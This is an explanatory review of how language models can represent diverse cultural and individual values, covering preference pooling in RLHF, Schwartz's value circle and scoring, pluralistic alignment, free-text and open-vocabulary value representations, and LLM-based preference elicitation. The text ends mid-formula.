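# Representing diverse cultural and individual values in language models without a formal value framework

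## Values, value frameworks and how language models are trained to follow them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of answering. They then train it again so that its answers suit the people who use it, a process called alignment. Much of this second training concerns quality, such as whether an answer is correct and clear. Some of it concerns values, meaning what an answer treats as important where people disagree about what is important.

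Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make models serve people whose values differ. This requires first putting those values into a form that a model can use. One option is a value framework, which is a fixed list of values taken from a theory, with definitions and stated relations between them. Researchers can then score each person on every value. The other option is to use ordinary language and everyday evidence, such as interviews, written descriptions and records of past choices.

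### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually align a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, people whose judgements developers record as data, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then pool the comparisons, fit a reward model to them and optimise the language model against the reward, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises the standard procedure. The reward model is a second model that gives any answer a single number.

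The link between choices and numbers is a short formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-reward option about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted percentages match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula treats people as noisy maximisers, who usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes.

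Developers also use variants of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In another variant, a model instead of a human rater picks the answer that better fits a written principle, for example that an answer should respect the user's freedom to decide. A document of such principles is called a constitution. It makes the standard visible, but somebody still has to write the principles and decide what happens when two conflict.

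### What pooling loses

Suppose a woman asks a model whether she should accept a promotion abroad. Her parents are growing frail and expect her to stay near them. Answer A encourages her to go, answer B encourages her to stay, and 60 of 100 raters prefer A.

The formula gives that 60% when the reward of A exceeds the reward of B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two very different groups of raters could produce this gap, and a developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell which group it came from. In one, 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. In the other, all 100 people are undecided, and each would choose A six times in ten.

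Optimisation then adds to the loss, because A has the higher reward and training pushes the model towards A for every user, including those who firmly agree with the 40. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 60% of raters like direct answers, 40% like caveats, and the model learns to be direct. A user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that fits them badly on all three.

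Part of the problem is that the standard formula assumes a single underlying preference mechanism for all raters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out. A common extension gives each rater a reliability parameter, which is high when the rater's choices closely follow the shared reward. This helps with careless raters but not with the 40, whose consistent choice of B now looks like poor reliability.

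Pooling is useful when a system must take a single action, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) grant in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. No theorem rules it out. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but reward models use continuous scores rather than rankings, so Gârbacea cites the theorem only as motivation. Still, every method of pooling favours somebody. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that a single reward implicitly weights the people whose preferences it reflects, even if nobody chose the weights.

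Comparisons also don't record raters' reasons. Two raters may both choose B, one out of affection for parents in general and the other out of respect for custom. If the woman's parents then urge her to go, the two raters might disagree, and no one could have predicted this from the data.

### Values, preferences, goals and norms

The most widely used definition of a value comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As restated in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), basic values are goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Schwartz (2022) adds that values are beliefs tied to feelings, that people use them as standards for judging actions and events, and that people often notice their values only when two of them conflict. The relative importance of the values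 at stake guides an action. Almost everyone in the example cares about both success and parents, but they differ over which should come first.

A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as one job above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are a poor foundation for describing what someone cares about. The same values can lead to a new preference when the facts change, for instance when a brother moves back home.

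A value is a kind of goal, but unlike an ordinary goal, it has no end point. A woman who wants a promotion is finished with that goal once she gets it, but if she values achievement, that will affect her next decision too. Norms concern specific conduct, such as the expectation that grown children visit at the new year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give norms more importance. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards.

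The word "value" also has a moral sense, which is easy to confuse with Schwartz's descriptive one. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a review of over 400 papers, separates values from instructions, intentions, preferences, desires and interests as possible targets of alignment. It describes a system aligned with values as one that does what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. Schwartz counts power as a value because people pursue it, whether or not others approve. A model could therefore represent a person's values in Schwartz's sense accurately without settling whether it should act on them.

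### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derives his values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Because all people face these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values. The original theory has ten values. The 2012 revision divides some of them and adds humility and face, making nineteen. The table condenses the definitions in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) and lists the values in their order round the circle.

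| Original value | What it aims at | In the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| (new) | Recognising one's own insignificance | Humility |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
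| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
| Security | Safety and stability | Societal; personal |
| (new) | Keeping one's public image | Face |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Resources; dominance |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |

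After stimulation, the circle returns to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can often serve both. For example, seeking success tends to go with seeking status. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict. The two broad conflicts are between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

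The woman's dilemma fits the circle fairly well. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives achievement and benevolence as an example of conflicting values, because seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others who need it. The side of the dilemma that concerns her parents is harder to place. Caring for them is benevolence, but Schwartz's earlier questionnaire classes honouring one's parents as conformity, and someone who stays because the family has always done so acts on tradition. Some researchers prefer to measure filial piety separately. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 13 articles on it, compared with 34 that used Schwartz's theory.

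The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour spectrum, which people can divide into as many named bands as they find useful. To test the finer division into nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in 10 countries. Their analyses distinguished all nineteen and largely confirmed the predicted order. All the samples were convenience samples, and about two thirds of the participants were university students, so the study can test the structure of values but cannot show how common each priority is. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later found that the questionnaire measured the nineteen values consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants.

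### From answers to a score profile

Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as one to whom "being very successful is important", and mark how much each person resembles them, rather than rating abstract words. Schwartz reasons that people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words. The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits, and the longest covers all nineteen values.

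GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, documents the scoring of the 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses. Raw answers run from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), so analysts first invert them by subtracting each from 7. They then average the items for each value and centre the result by subtracting the person's mean over all 21 items, which corrects for some people's tendency to agree with nearly everything.

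Take two invented respondents. Mina marks most portraits as like her, and her inverted answers average 5.0. Tom is sparing, and his average 3.0.

| | Mina | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence items, inverted | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Benevolence, raw score | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Benevolence, centred | 5.0 − 5.0 = 0 | 4.0 − 3.0 = +1.0 |
| Achievement items, inverted | 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| Achievement, raw score | 4.5 | 2.5 |
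| Achievement, centred | 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |

Mina looks both kinder and more ambitious than Tom on raw scores. Centring shows that benevolence ranks higher among Tom's priorities than among hers, and that achievement is an equally low priority for both. A person's full set of centred scores is their score profile. It records only relative priorities, so if Mina really does care more than Tom about everything, centring removes that difference.

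Such a profile is also less precise than its decimal scores suggest. The short version measures most values with two items, and Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. The 57-item version has a reliability of 0.77 for the ten values and takes most people four to eight minutes. The short version is adequate for comparing large groups, but the longer one is safer for advising one person.

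Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, show how a person's score profile can guide a model's answers. A labelling model marks how relevant each of the nineteen values is to a question (0, 0.5 or 1), and the program multiplies that mark by the person's centred score. The two values with the highest products then guide the answer. If both of Tom's values above were fully relevant to a question, the products would be 1.0 for benevolence and −0.5 for achievement, so the advice would lean towards family.

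Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, name two other frameworks as complements to Schwartz's. Hofstede's cultural dimensions describe whole national cultures with scores on scales such as individualism versus collectivism. Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral judgements by a handful of underlying concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The World Values Survey is a body of data rather than a theory. Its interviewers have asked people in many countries about family, religion, work and politics in repeated rounds since 1981.

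### Three kinds of pluralism

Knowing people's values does not settle what a model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three aims, and most later work has kept its terms. Under each aim, a model should respond differently to the woman's question about the post abroad.

Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the range of reasonable answers. It might give the case for going, for going on conditions (a fixed return date, paid help at home), and for staying. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone must still decide which answers qualify, and a poor decision can give fringe views false balance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports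 the view that this aim is compatible with existing training, because long answers already tend to mention several perspectives.

Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a perspective that someone has specified. If the woman explains that she puts her parents' care before her career, the advice should start from that priority and stay consistent with it. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the answer is not enough. A model told only her nationality may change its advice a great deal but only repeat a stereotype.

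Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. Suppose that 50% of a population would tell her to go, 30% to go on conditions and 20% to stay. Over many runs, the model should give those answers in about those shares. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the group, M the model and H the humans in that group. For the woman herself this would be an odd service, since she would receive one answer drawn at random. It makes sense for a researcher who wants to simulate a population or try out a survey. It also forces a choice of reference population, the people whose judgements define success. Her home town and the country she may move to could well give different shares.

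Researchers have pursued Overton pluralism much less than the other two aims. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by aim and reference population, counting a work more than once if it tested several combinations. This gave 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism.

All three aims require someone to specify what people value, and Schwartz's framework offers a ready vocabulary with known conflicts between values and a tested questionnaire. But the woman probably wouldn't describe herself in nineteen numbers. She might write a free-text description, which states values in ordinary language with no fixed list or format, saying that she owes her parents her education and that her brother has never helped. She could also supply demonstrations, such as earlier choices between work and family. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build on Schwartz, but even they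 hold that their method would work with any sufficiently defined list, including one drawn from what individuals or communities report themselves. How far can descriptions and examples replace a framework, and what is lost without its list?

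## Choosing how to represent values: fixed lists, free text, examples or structured text

Developers can write down the woman's values in four main ways. They can score her on a framework, ask her for a free-text description, collect demonstrations, or use a structured description. A structured description follows a set format but can name any value. The table gives an invented version of her view in each form.

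| Form | Her view in this form |
|---|---|
| Score profile | Benevolence (caring) +1.2; achievement +0.7; tradition +0.1; stimulation −0.5; and so on through the list |
| Free-text description | My parents went without so that I could study, and my brother has never helped them. I want this job, but I couldn't enjoy it if they had to manage alone. |
| Demonstrations | She refused a transfer while her father was in hospital. She took a harder job in her home town. Last winter she hired a nurse and kept her working hours. |
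| Structured description | Value: being there for my parents. What I look for: someone they trust can reach them quickly; they have a say. When it can give way: they have good care and want me to go. |

Suppose her employer improves the offer by limiting the post to two years and paying for a flight home every month. A model can infer from the scores that caring matters more to her than success, so its advice should lean towards staying, but the scores don't help it weigh the flights or the end date. The free text identifies the obstacle, which is that nobody else looks after her parents. A monthly flight doesn't remove it, and the text leaves open whether a paid carer would. The demonstrations suggest that a carer might, since she has hired a nurse before, but she may have done so only because her manager refused her leave. The structured description covers this point directly because its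 format has a field for exceptions, so somebody had to ask her about them.

Free text is easy to collect, and the person it describes can read and correct it. Demonstrations suit people who find it hard to describe themselves, and they record real trade-offs. But choices reflect more than values. As Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A model can turn demonstrations into a value profile, a short text describing the values behind them, but it has to guess why the person made those choices. Structured descriptions, such as values cards, take more work to collect and depend on well-chosen fields.

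### What a fixed list offers

People who use a formal framework at least have to say what they mean by a value, which much alignment research does not do. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The sample somewhat inflates the 82% figure because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works on training models with human feedback, where preferences are the usual data. This sampling does not explain the 79% figure as easily.

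Schwartz's framework also comes with a tested measure. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, chose it for a study of what a chatbot can infer about its users because it is meant to apply in all cultures, people's values stay fairly stable through life, and the long questionnaire has three items for each of nineteen values. They needed a standard to compare the chatbot's guesses against. A free-text description doesn't provide one, so only the woman can say whether a model has summarised her paragraph badly.

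Scores are also comparable, so when people in two countries respond to the same portraits, a researcher can ask which group gives more weight to security. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) even gave the 40-portrait version to Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. One portrait in that version, quoted in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), describes a woman who wants to show her abilities and have people admire what she does. Everyone who takes the questionnaire must respond to that portrait, including people who would never have brought up admiration. Free-text descriptions have no shared questions, so if one person writes about her parents and another about her church, a reader can't tell which of them cares more about family.

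With Schwartz's circle, a developer can predict from the scores which users will face hard trade-offs between values. The list also makes it possible to check a model's answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a second model rate each answer from 1 to 6 on all nineteen values and compare the ratings with the user's score profile. They tell the rating model to judge only the answer's recommendation, trade-offs and reasoning, and to ignore any value the answer merely names, since an answer could otherwise score higher on benevolence just by using the word.

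### Abstract labels and particular cases

All of this works only if people can tell which value is at stake. Twelve annotators for *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) picked the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, using a guide to the definitions. Two people labelled each text, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement comes from forcing a single choice on texts that express two neighbouring values. But the study only used texts for which two language models had already agreed on the main value, and everyday speech is probably less clear.

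A second complaint is that priorities shift with context. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues give the example of someone who usually puts freedom before safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. They developed a method called Axies for drawing up a list of values for one context, and then tested such lists against Schwartz's ten values.

Axies draws values from the reasons that Dutch citizens gave in two public consultations, with 59,461 opinions on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 on a municipality's energy policy. Two groups of three annotators each made one list of values per consultation. Annotators read one opinion at a time and name the value behind it. A program picks each new opinion to be as different as possible from those the group has already seen, so a few people can cover a large collection without reading all of it. The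 group then meets to review the most similar pairs of values, merge or separate them, and write a defining goal for each value. One citizen wrote that loneliness and isolation were a bigger killer than the virus, and one group's list has the value "mental health", with loneliness among its keywords. The energy lists include landscape preservation, energy independence and regional benefits. Each annotator spent a little over an hour reading per list, and each group spent up to two hours merging.

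Two people with a background in policy then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences on each value. The lists made for a context scored clearly higher in that context than Schwartz's did. A second test gave stronger evidence. Liscio and colleagues asked 72 crowd workers to label opinions, 100 from each consultation, with one of the lists. The workers applied the context-specific values more often and agreed more on which opinions they fit. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached even a "fair" level. List length can't explain this for COVID-19, where the new lists had 9 and 11 values, close to Schwartz's ten.

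Yet the workers rated the definitions of Schwartz's values clearer than those of the energy values, and not significantly different in clarity from those of the COVID-19 values. People can apparently understand an abstract value well and still disagree about whether a particular opinion expresses it. This matters for any system that has to match a user's scores to a question, because the disagreement arises in that step.

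Only six annotators produced the lists, and all of them were researchers working on values. They and the two policy raters were highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Agreement was low for every list, so the advantage is only relative. Someone must also define each context and make a new list for it, and a citizen's priority on energy independence can't be compared with anything in the COVID-19 list. In the energy case, single Schwartz values such as universalism and self-direction each matched several of the new values. A developer could therefore keep both kinds of list, using Schwartz's for comparisons and a local one for decisions.

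Smart and colleagues go further, objecting to the idea that all people share a fixed set of basic values that stays much the same through adult life. They propose treating values as anthropologists do, as things that take different forms in different social circumstances. The Axies results give this view some support. They argue less convincingly that Schwartz's theory is "ultimately monistic" because people resolve conflicts by ranking their values. They define monism as the view that a single value explains all the others, which ranking doesn't imply. The woman can put care before achievement without believing that achievement is valuable only for the care it produces.

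### What coverage figures can show

The third complaint is that psychologists fixed the list before anyone asked the people concerned, so it may leave out some of their values. Two studies of real conversations with chatbots provide evidence on this, and both seem at first to favour Schwartz's list.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of February 2025, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. A language model then listed the values in each conversation. It counted any consideration that seemed to shape Claude's answers but, to protect users' privacy, only the values that users stated outright, so it found no user values in more than half of the conversations. In total, it found 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 human values. The researchers sorted the AI values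 into a taxonomy with five top categories (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal) and report that all of Schwartz's values "seem to have an equivalent" in it. Stimulation, for example, corresponds to intellectual curiosity and playfulness, among others.

The comparison suggests that the long list contains Schwartz's, but it doesn't show the reverse. Huang and colleagues did find a gap in that other direction. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all the AI values that the model recorded, and few of the frameworks they examined have room for epistemic values such as logical coherence.

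How much this gap matters depends on what one wants to represent. The values that users stated most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and many of these statements were probably about what users wanted from a piece of writing, not how they wanted to live. Schwartz counts a goal as a value only if it holds across situations, so wanting a clear email doesn't qualify. A developer may still want to know that a user prefers evidence to reassurance, which a Schwartz profile can't record. The large numbers also reflect finer distinctions. The taxonomy includes "autonomy" as a personal right, a way of running a team, a patient's say over treatment and a learner's growing independence. Whether these count as four values or one depends on how finely one chooses to divide them. The taxonomy also has a single entry for "filial piety", which Schwartz's list splits across values.

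In the second study, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected texts written by language models, had another model name the values in them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 123 values. They then drew 512 conversations between people and chatbots from a public collection, choosing four types likely to involve values, such as discussions of characters or business strategy. A program found at least 6 of the 123 values in every conversation, and 47.6 on average. Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations.

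So the ten values left out roughly 36 of the 512 conversations, which looks like a small loss. But a percentage of this kind depends heavily on the number of labels and on how readily the program finds a match. If a conversation counts as covered once a single label fits, and if the program assigned each label at random with probability p, then n labels would cover a share of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each label matched conversations at random with p = 0.05, ten labels would cover 40% of conversations and 123 labels would cover 99.8%, even though the matches would be meaningless. With p = 0.23, ten labels would cover 93%. The real program doesn't match at random, but it found nearly 40% of the lexicon in the average conversation. It matched labels so readily that a longer list would have covered more conversations regardless of its quality.

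Even if the program made no mistakes, a match would show only that some label applies. The woman's paragraph would count as covered under benevolence, but the label would leave out her debt to her parents and her brother's absence. Coverage figures can reveal large gaps, such as a whole area of life that a list has no word for, but not whether a label captures what matters to someone or separates people who would decide differently. A better test would be whether, among people with the same scores, their own words predict how their choices differ.

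Ye and colleagues then reduced their lexicon to five broad factors, one of which is rationality. A classifier that used these factors picked the safer of two language models 87% of the time, compared with 74% for Schwartz's ten values and 81% for his four broader groups, though the spreads were wide, at 9 to 16 points. As in the Axies study, a list that researchers drew from the material they were studying worked better for that material. But the material here was only English text written by language models, so the result gives little reason to replace Schwartz's list when describing people.

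### Value Kaleidoscope and open vocabularies

Another option is to let a model name whatever values a situation raises, without a fixed list. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, which covers values, rights and duties. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 list what might count for or against the action in each of 31,000 everyday situations that people had typed into an earlier online demonstration. This produced 218,000 items, including about 4,200 different values and 12,800 different duties. For example, when someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the action and the friend's well-being counts for it.

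They then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on these data. Given a new situation, it generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, drops those it rates as irrelevant, removes near-repetitions, and marks each of the rest as supporting or opposing the action. An extension adds these up into a verdict on an action a:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

Here R is the relevance of a consideration v to the action, and V(v | a) is its direction. An example with invented relevance scores, counting support as +1 and opposition as −1, is accepting a job abroad while one's parents grow frail. Professional growth (0.9) and independence (0.4) support the move, and the duty to care for one's parents (0.9) opposes it. The verdict is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.9 = +0.4, a mild yes. Users can see what produced the result and set the weight of any consideration to zero. Doing so for independence, for example, lowers the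 sum to 0.

In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the items. When asked for anything missing, annotators made suggestions only 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because Sorensen and colleagues note that crowd workers found it hard to think of additions. Someone who has read seven plausible considerations may not add an eighth simply because they want to move on. A further 613 annotators from varied backgrounds showed no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States.

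The model was weakest at judging relevance. Its relevance scores correlated with human judgements at only 0.25 to 0.31, probably because it had learned to predict what GPT-4 would list rather than what people find relevant. The verdict depends on these scores. They also depend on the situation, not the person, so everyone who describes the same dilemma gets the same +0.4 until they change the weights by hand. A system with an open vocabulary doesn't need a fixed list of values, but it still needs a source of priorities, which a score profile supplies.

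Kaleido represents values as short labels or phrases. In *Bottom-up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) instead extract whole statements of value from texts and test whether other texts agree or conflict with them. A statement such as "children should repay their parents' sacrifices" includes a reason that the label "family" would omit.

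### The same people in scores and in their own words

At least one study has compared free text with Schwartz scores for the same people, though it predates modern language models. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people on a crowdwork site to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and to complete the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people directly rate 57 items. They used a program to find words that tended to occur together in the essays, which yielded sixteen themes, including faith, empathy, family, work and honesty.

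The links between themes and scores made sense but were weak. For example, people who used many religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But the researchers marked a link in their table if a theme and a score shared just 1% of their variance, and classed it as stronger from 4%. If both methods measured the same thing, the overlap should have been much larger. Some of the shortfall surely comes from counting words, a crude method that could not tell "I value honesty" from "I struggle with honesty".

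One respondent, Participant Z, is represented by both an essay and a set of value scores. The essay describes someone who tries to behave morally towards everyone, enjoys talking to people who are in the mood for it, works hard to earn money honestly, and keeps a positive attitude. The centred scores are 0.88 for self-direction, 0.61 for hedonism and −1.72 for power, with the other seven between −0.32 and 0.28. Boyd and colleagues find a coherent set of ideas in the essay but no strong or coherent values in the scores. This slightly undervalues the scores. They contain nothing about earning money honestly, but they do show that Participant Z has very little interest in power. The essay never mentions this, since people who write about what matters to them rarely list what doesn't matter to them.

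The study also reports that free text predicted behaviour better than the questionnaire did. This evidence is weaker, because the behaviour came from a second essay, in which the same people described their past week. Someone who writes "church" when asked about values will probably write it again when describing their week, which gives free text an advantage over the questionnaire. The word is among the examples for a theme in both sets of essays.

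In a related comparison, Yun and colleagues had twenty people chat with a companion bot for a month, exchanging about 160 messages each. A modern language model then used the chats to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately with their actual answers once the researchers combined the item scores into a score for each value. The predictions were too high for self-direction and too low for tradition. People may not talk about customs in casual chat, or the model may be biased towards predicting independent-minded answers, and these explanations would call for different remedies. Participants complained that the model gave too much weight to things they had happened to mention and missed cultural nuance.

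Neither study settles whether a developer should give a model scores or descriptions. To find out, researchers would need to collect both from the same people, give each to the same model, and have those people judge the advice or compare it with their later choices.

### Can a model reason consistently from text?

Even if free text carries more information about a person, a developer may hesitate to rely on it for a reason that Edelman and colleagues give. They criticise what they call values-as-text, the practice of writing values in ordinary language without any commitment to what a value is or how values relate to each other. This includes constitutions, written policies for model behaviour and instructions in prompts.

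Part of the objection is that a principle gives a model too little to reason from. Suppose a model has a principle to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers because they help the student pass, refuse because that helps the student learn, or explain the concepts as a compromise. The principle doesn't determine which, so the model falls back on patterns from its training and may choose differently next time. If the model also has a principle to be safe, developers who see a bad answer can't tell whether it misread "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them. If they add a third principle to fix this, they can't predict the model's behaviour under all three from its behaviour under the first two.

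The other part concerns what gets into the text. When people can write anything, some write slogans. "Family Values" can signal political loyalty or summarize a considered view about raising children, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. A public exercise in writing a constitution produced the statement "The AI should be fun". In long conversations, a model may also suggest a value that the user accepts out of politeness, and that value is then recorded as the user's own.

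Much of this is a case against vague text. "Be helpful" doesn't settle the exam case because it doesn't mention exams. An equally plain principle would settle it by telling the model to explain the method when a student asks about graded work, and to leave the answers to the student. "The AI should be fun" needs an example of when and for whom. When someone gives a slogan, the interviewer should ask what they have in mind. Edelman and colleagues reply that follow-up questions only postpone the problem, since a model without a theory of values can't recognise a good answer. But an interviewer can use a simple written criterion, such as whether the answer would help a stranger predict the person's choice in a new case. Slogans are a problem for frameworks too, which is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh had to tell their rating model to ignore the names of values.

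Clearer writing can't fix the other problems the objection raises. No text can list every future case, so executors (the models or rules that apply the principles) will sometimes interpret the same words differently. Nor can a developer prove from a text that a model will never give a certain kind of harmful advice. These are limits of text itself, but moving to a framework doesn't remove them. Arithmetic on a score profile always gives the same result for the same inputs, but a language model first has to judge which values a question involves, and that judgement is uncertain. Borrowed opinions are a separate problem, and a record of who first proposed each sentence would deal with it, whatever form the values take.

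Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it has procedures for interpretation, precedents and defined roles. This weakens the case for formal structure, since all of these are expressed in ordinary language. A bare list of principles lacks worked cases and rules for resolving conflicts, but a developer can write those in ordinary language too.

Their own proposal is "thick models of value", which constrain the form of a value and leave its content open, as a grammar constrains sentences without dictating what people say. They describe four ways of doing this:

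- restrict what a value may be about, or the format in which people state it;
- accept a value only if it has a link to real practices, for example because people came to it by facing a moral situation;
- check whether it does a job that values should do, such as remaining useful across many situations;
- require that a new value improve on an old one. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

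Values cards take the first approach. They record what a person attends to when making a choice and leave out anything that is only a means to another end. The last of the four ideas goes beyond both Schwartz's circle and a plain description, because the circle shows that two values conflict but not how someone might reconcile them.

The form is less neutral than the comparison with grammar implies. Edelman and colleagues give the acquisition of wealth as an example of what a process like that of values cards should exclude, because wealth serves other ends. Schwartz's list, however, includes control over resources. The choice of system would therefore determine whether a user's desire to be rich counts as a value, before anyone had discussed whether it is a good thing to want. The proposal is also largely untested. In their own comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick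 models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Smart and colleagues also want thicker accounts of values, but by "thick" they mean that a description includes the social setting. The woman's remark about her brother is thick by this standard, while her score for benevolence is thin, and putting her view into a strict format might make it thinner. The standard is also hard to apply. When they classified their 94 papers as thin or thick, pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.24. A developer who wants to build a thick model will first need a definition that two readers apply in the same way.

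## Asking people about their values

The simplest way to get the woman's values in her own words is to ask her to write a paragraph. But people leave out what they haven't thought of, and she would probably not mention paid care unless an interviewer brought it up. Human interviewers are expensive, so since 2023 researchers have tried using language models instead.

### Letting a model ask the questions

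*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called generative active task elicitation. A model reads a short description of the task and the conversation so far, then asks the question it predicts will be most informative. The researchers tried open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented edge cases. With an open question, the model might ask the woman what would have to be in place before she could leave. With a yes-or-no question, it might ask whether she would trust a paid carer. With an edge case, it might describe an offer that arrives just after her brother has moved in with their parents, and ask whether she would take it.

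The researchers tested the method in three domains: which online articles a person wants to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The 388 participants had about five minutes each. Some answered the model's questions and others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the article domain, two further groups labelled existing articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 used what each person had written to estimate how likely that person was to say yes to each case. The researchers scored it by the probability it had given to the person's actual answer.

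The model's questions beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score, and in 7 of 10 on a score that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three domains. For articles, the model's questions also clearly beat labelling, and open questions did best. Participants found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less so. But each group had only about 20 to 30 people. The bread domain was the only one about moral values, and no advantage over paragraphs was statistically significant there.

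Participants in the study also overestimated how well they had described their own preferences. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email domain, predictions based on the participants' paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one ending in .edu.

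### Choosing the most informative question

A model that has only been told to ask good questions keeps no explicit record of what it is unsure about. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one. Their system, OPEN, first has a language model list ten features that could matter in a domain, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate program then keeps many guesses about how much weight the person gives to each feature. For every question it could ask, it calculates the expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty on average:

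EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

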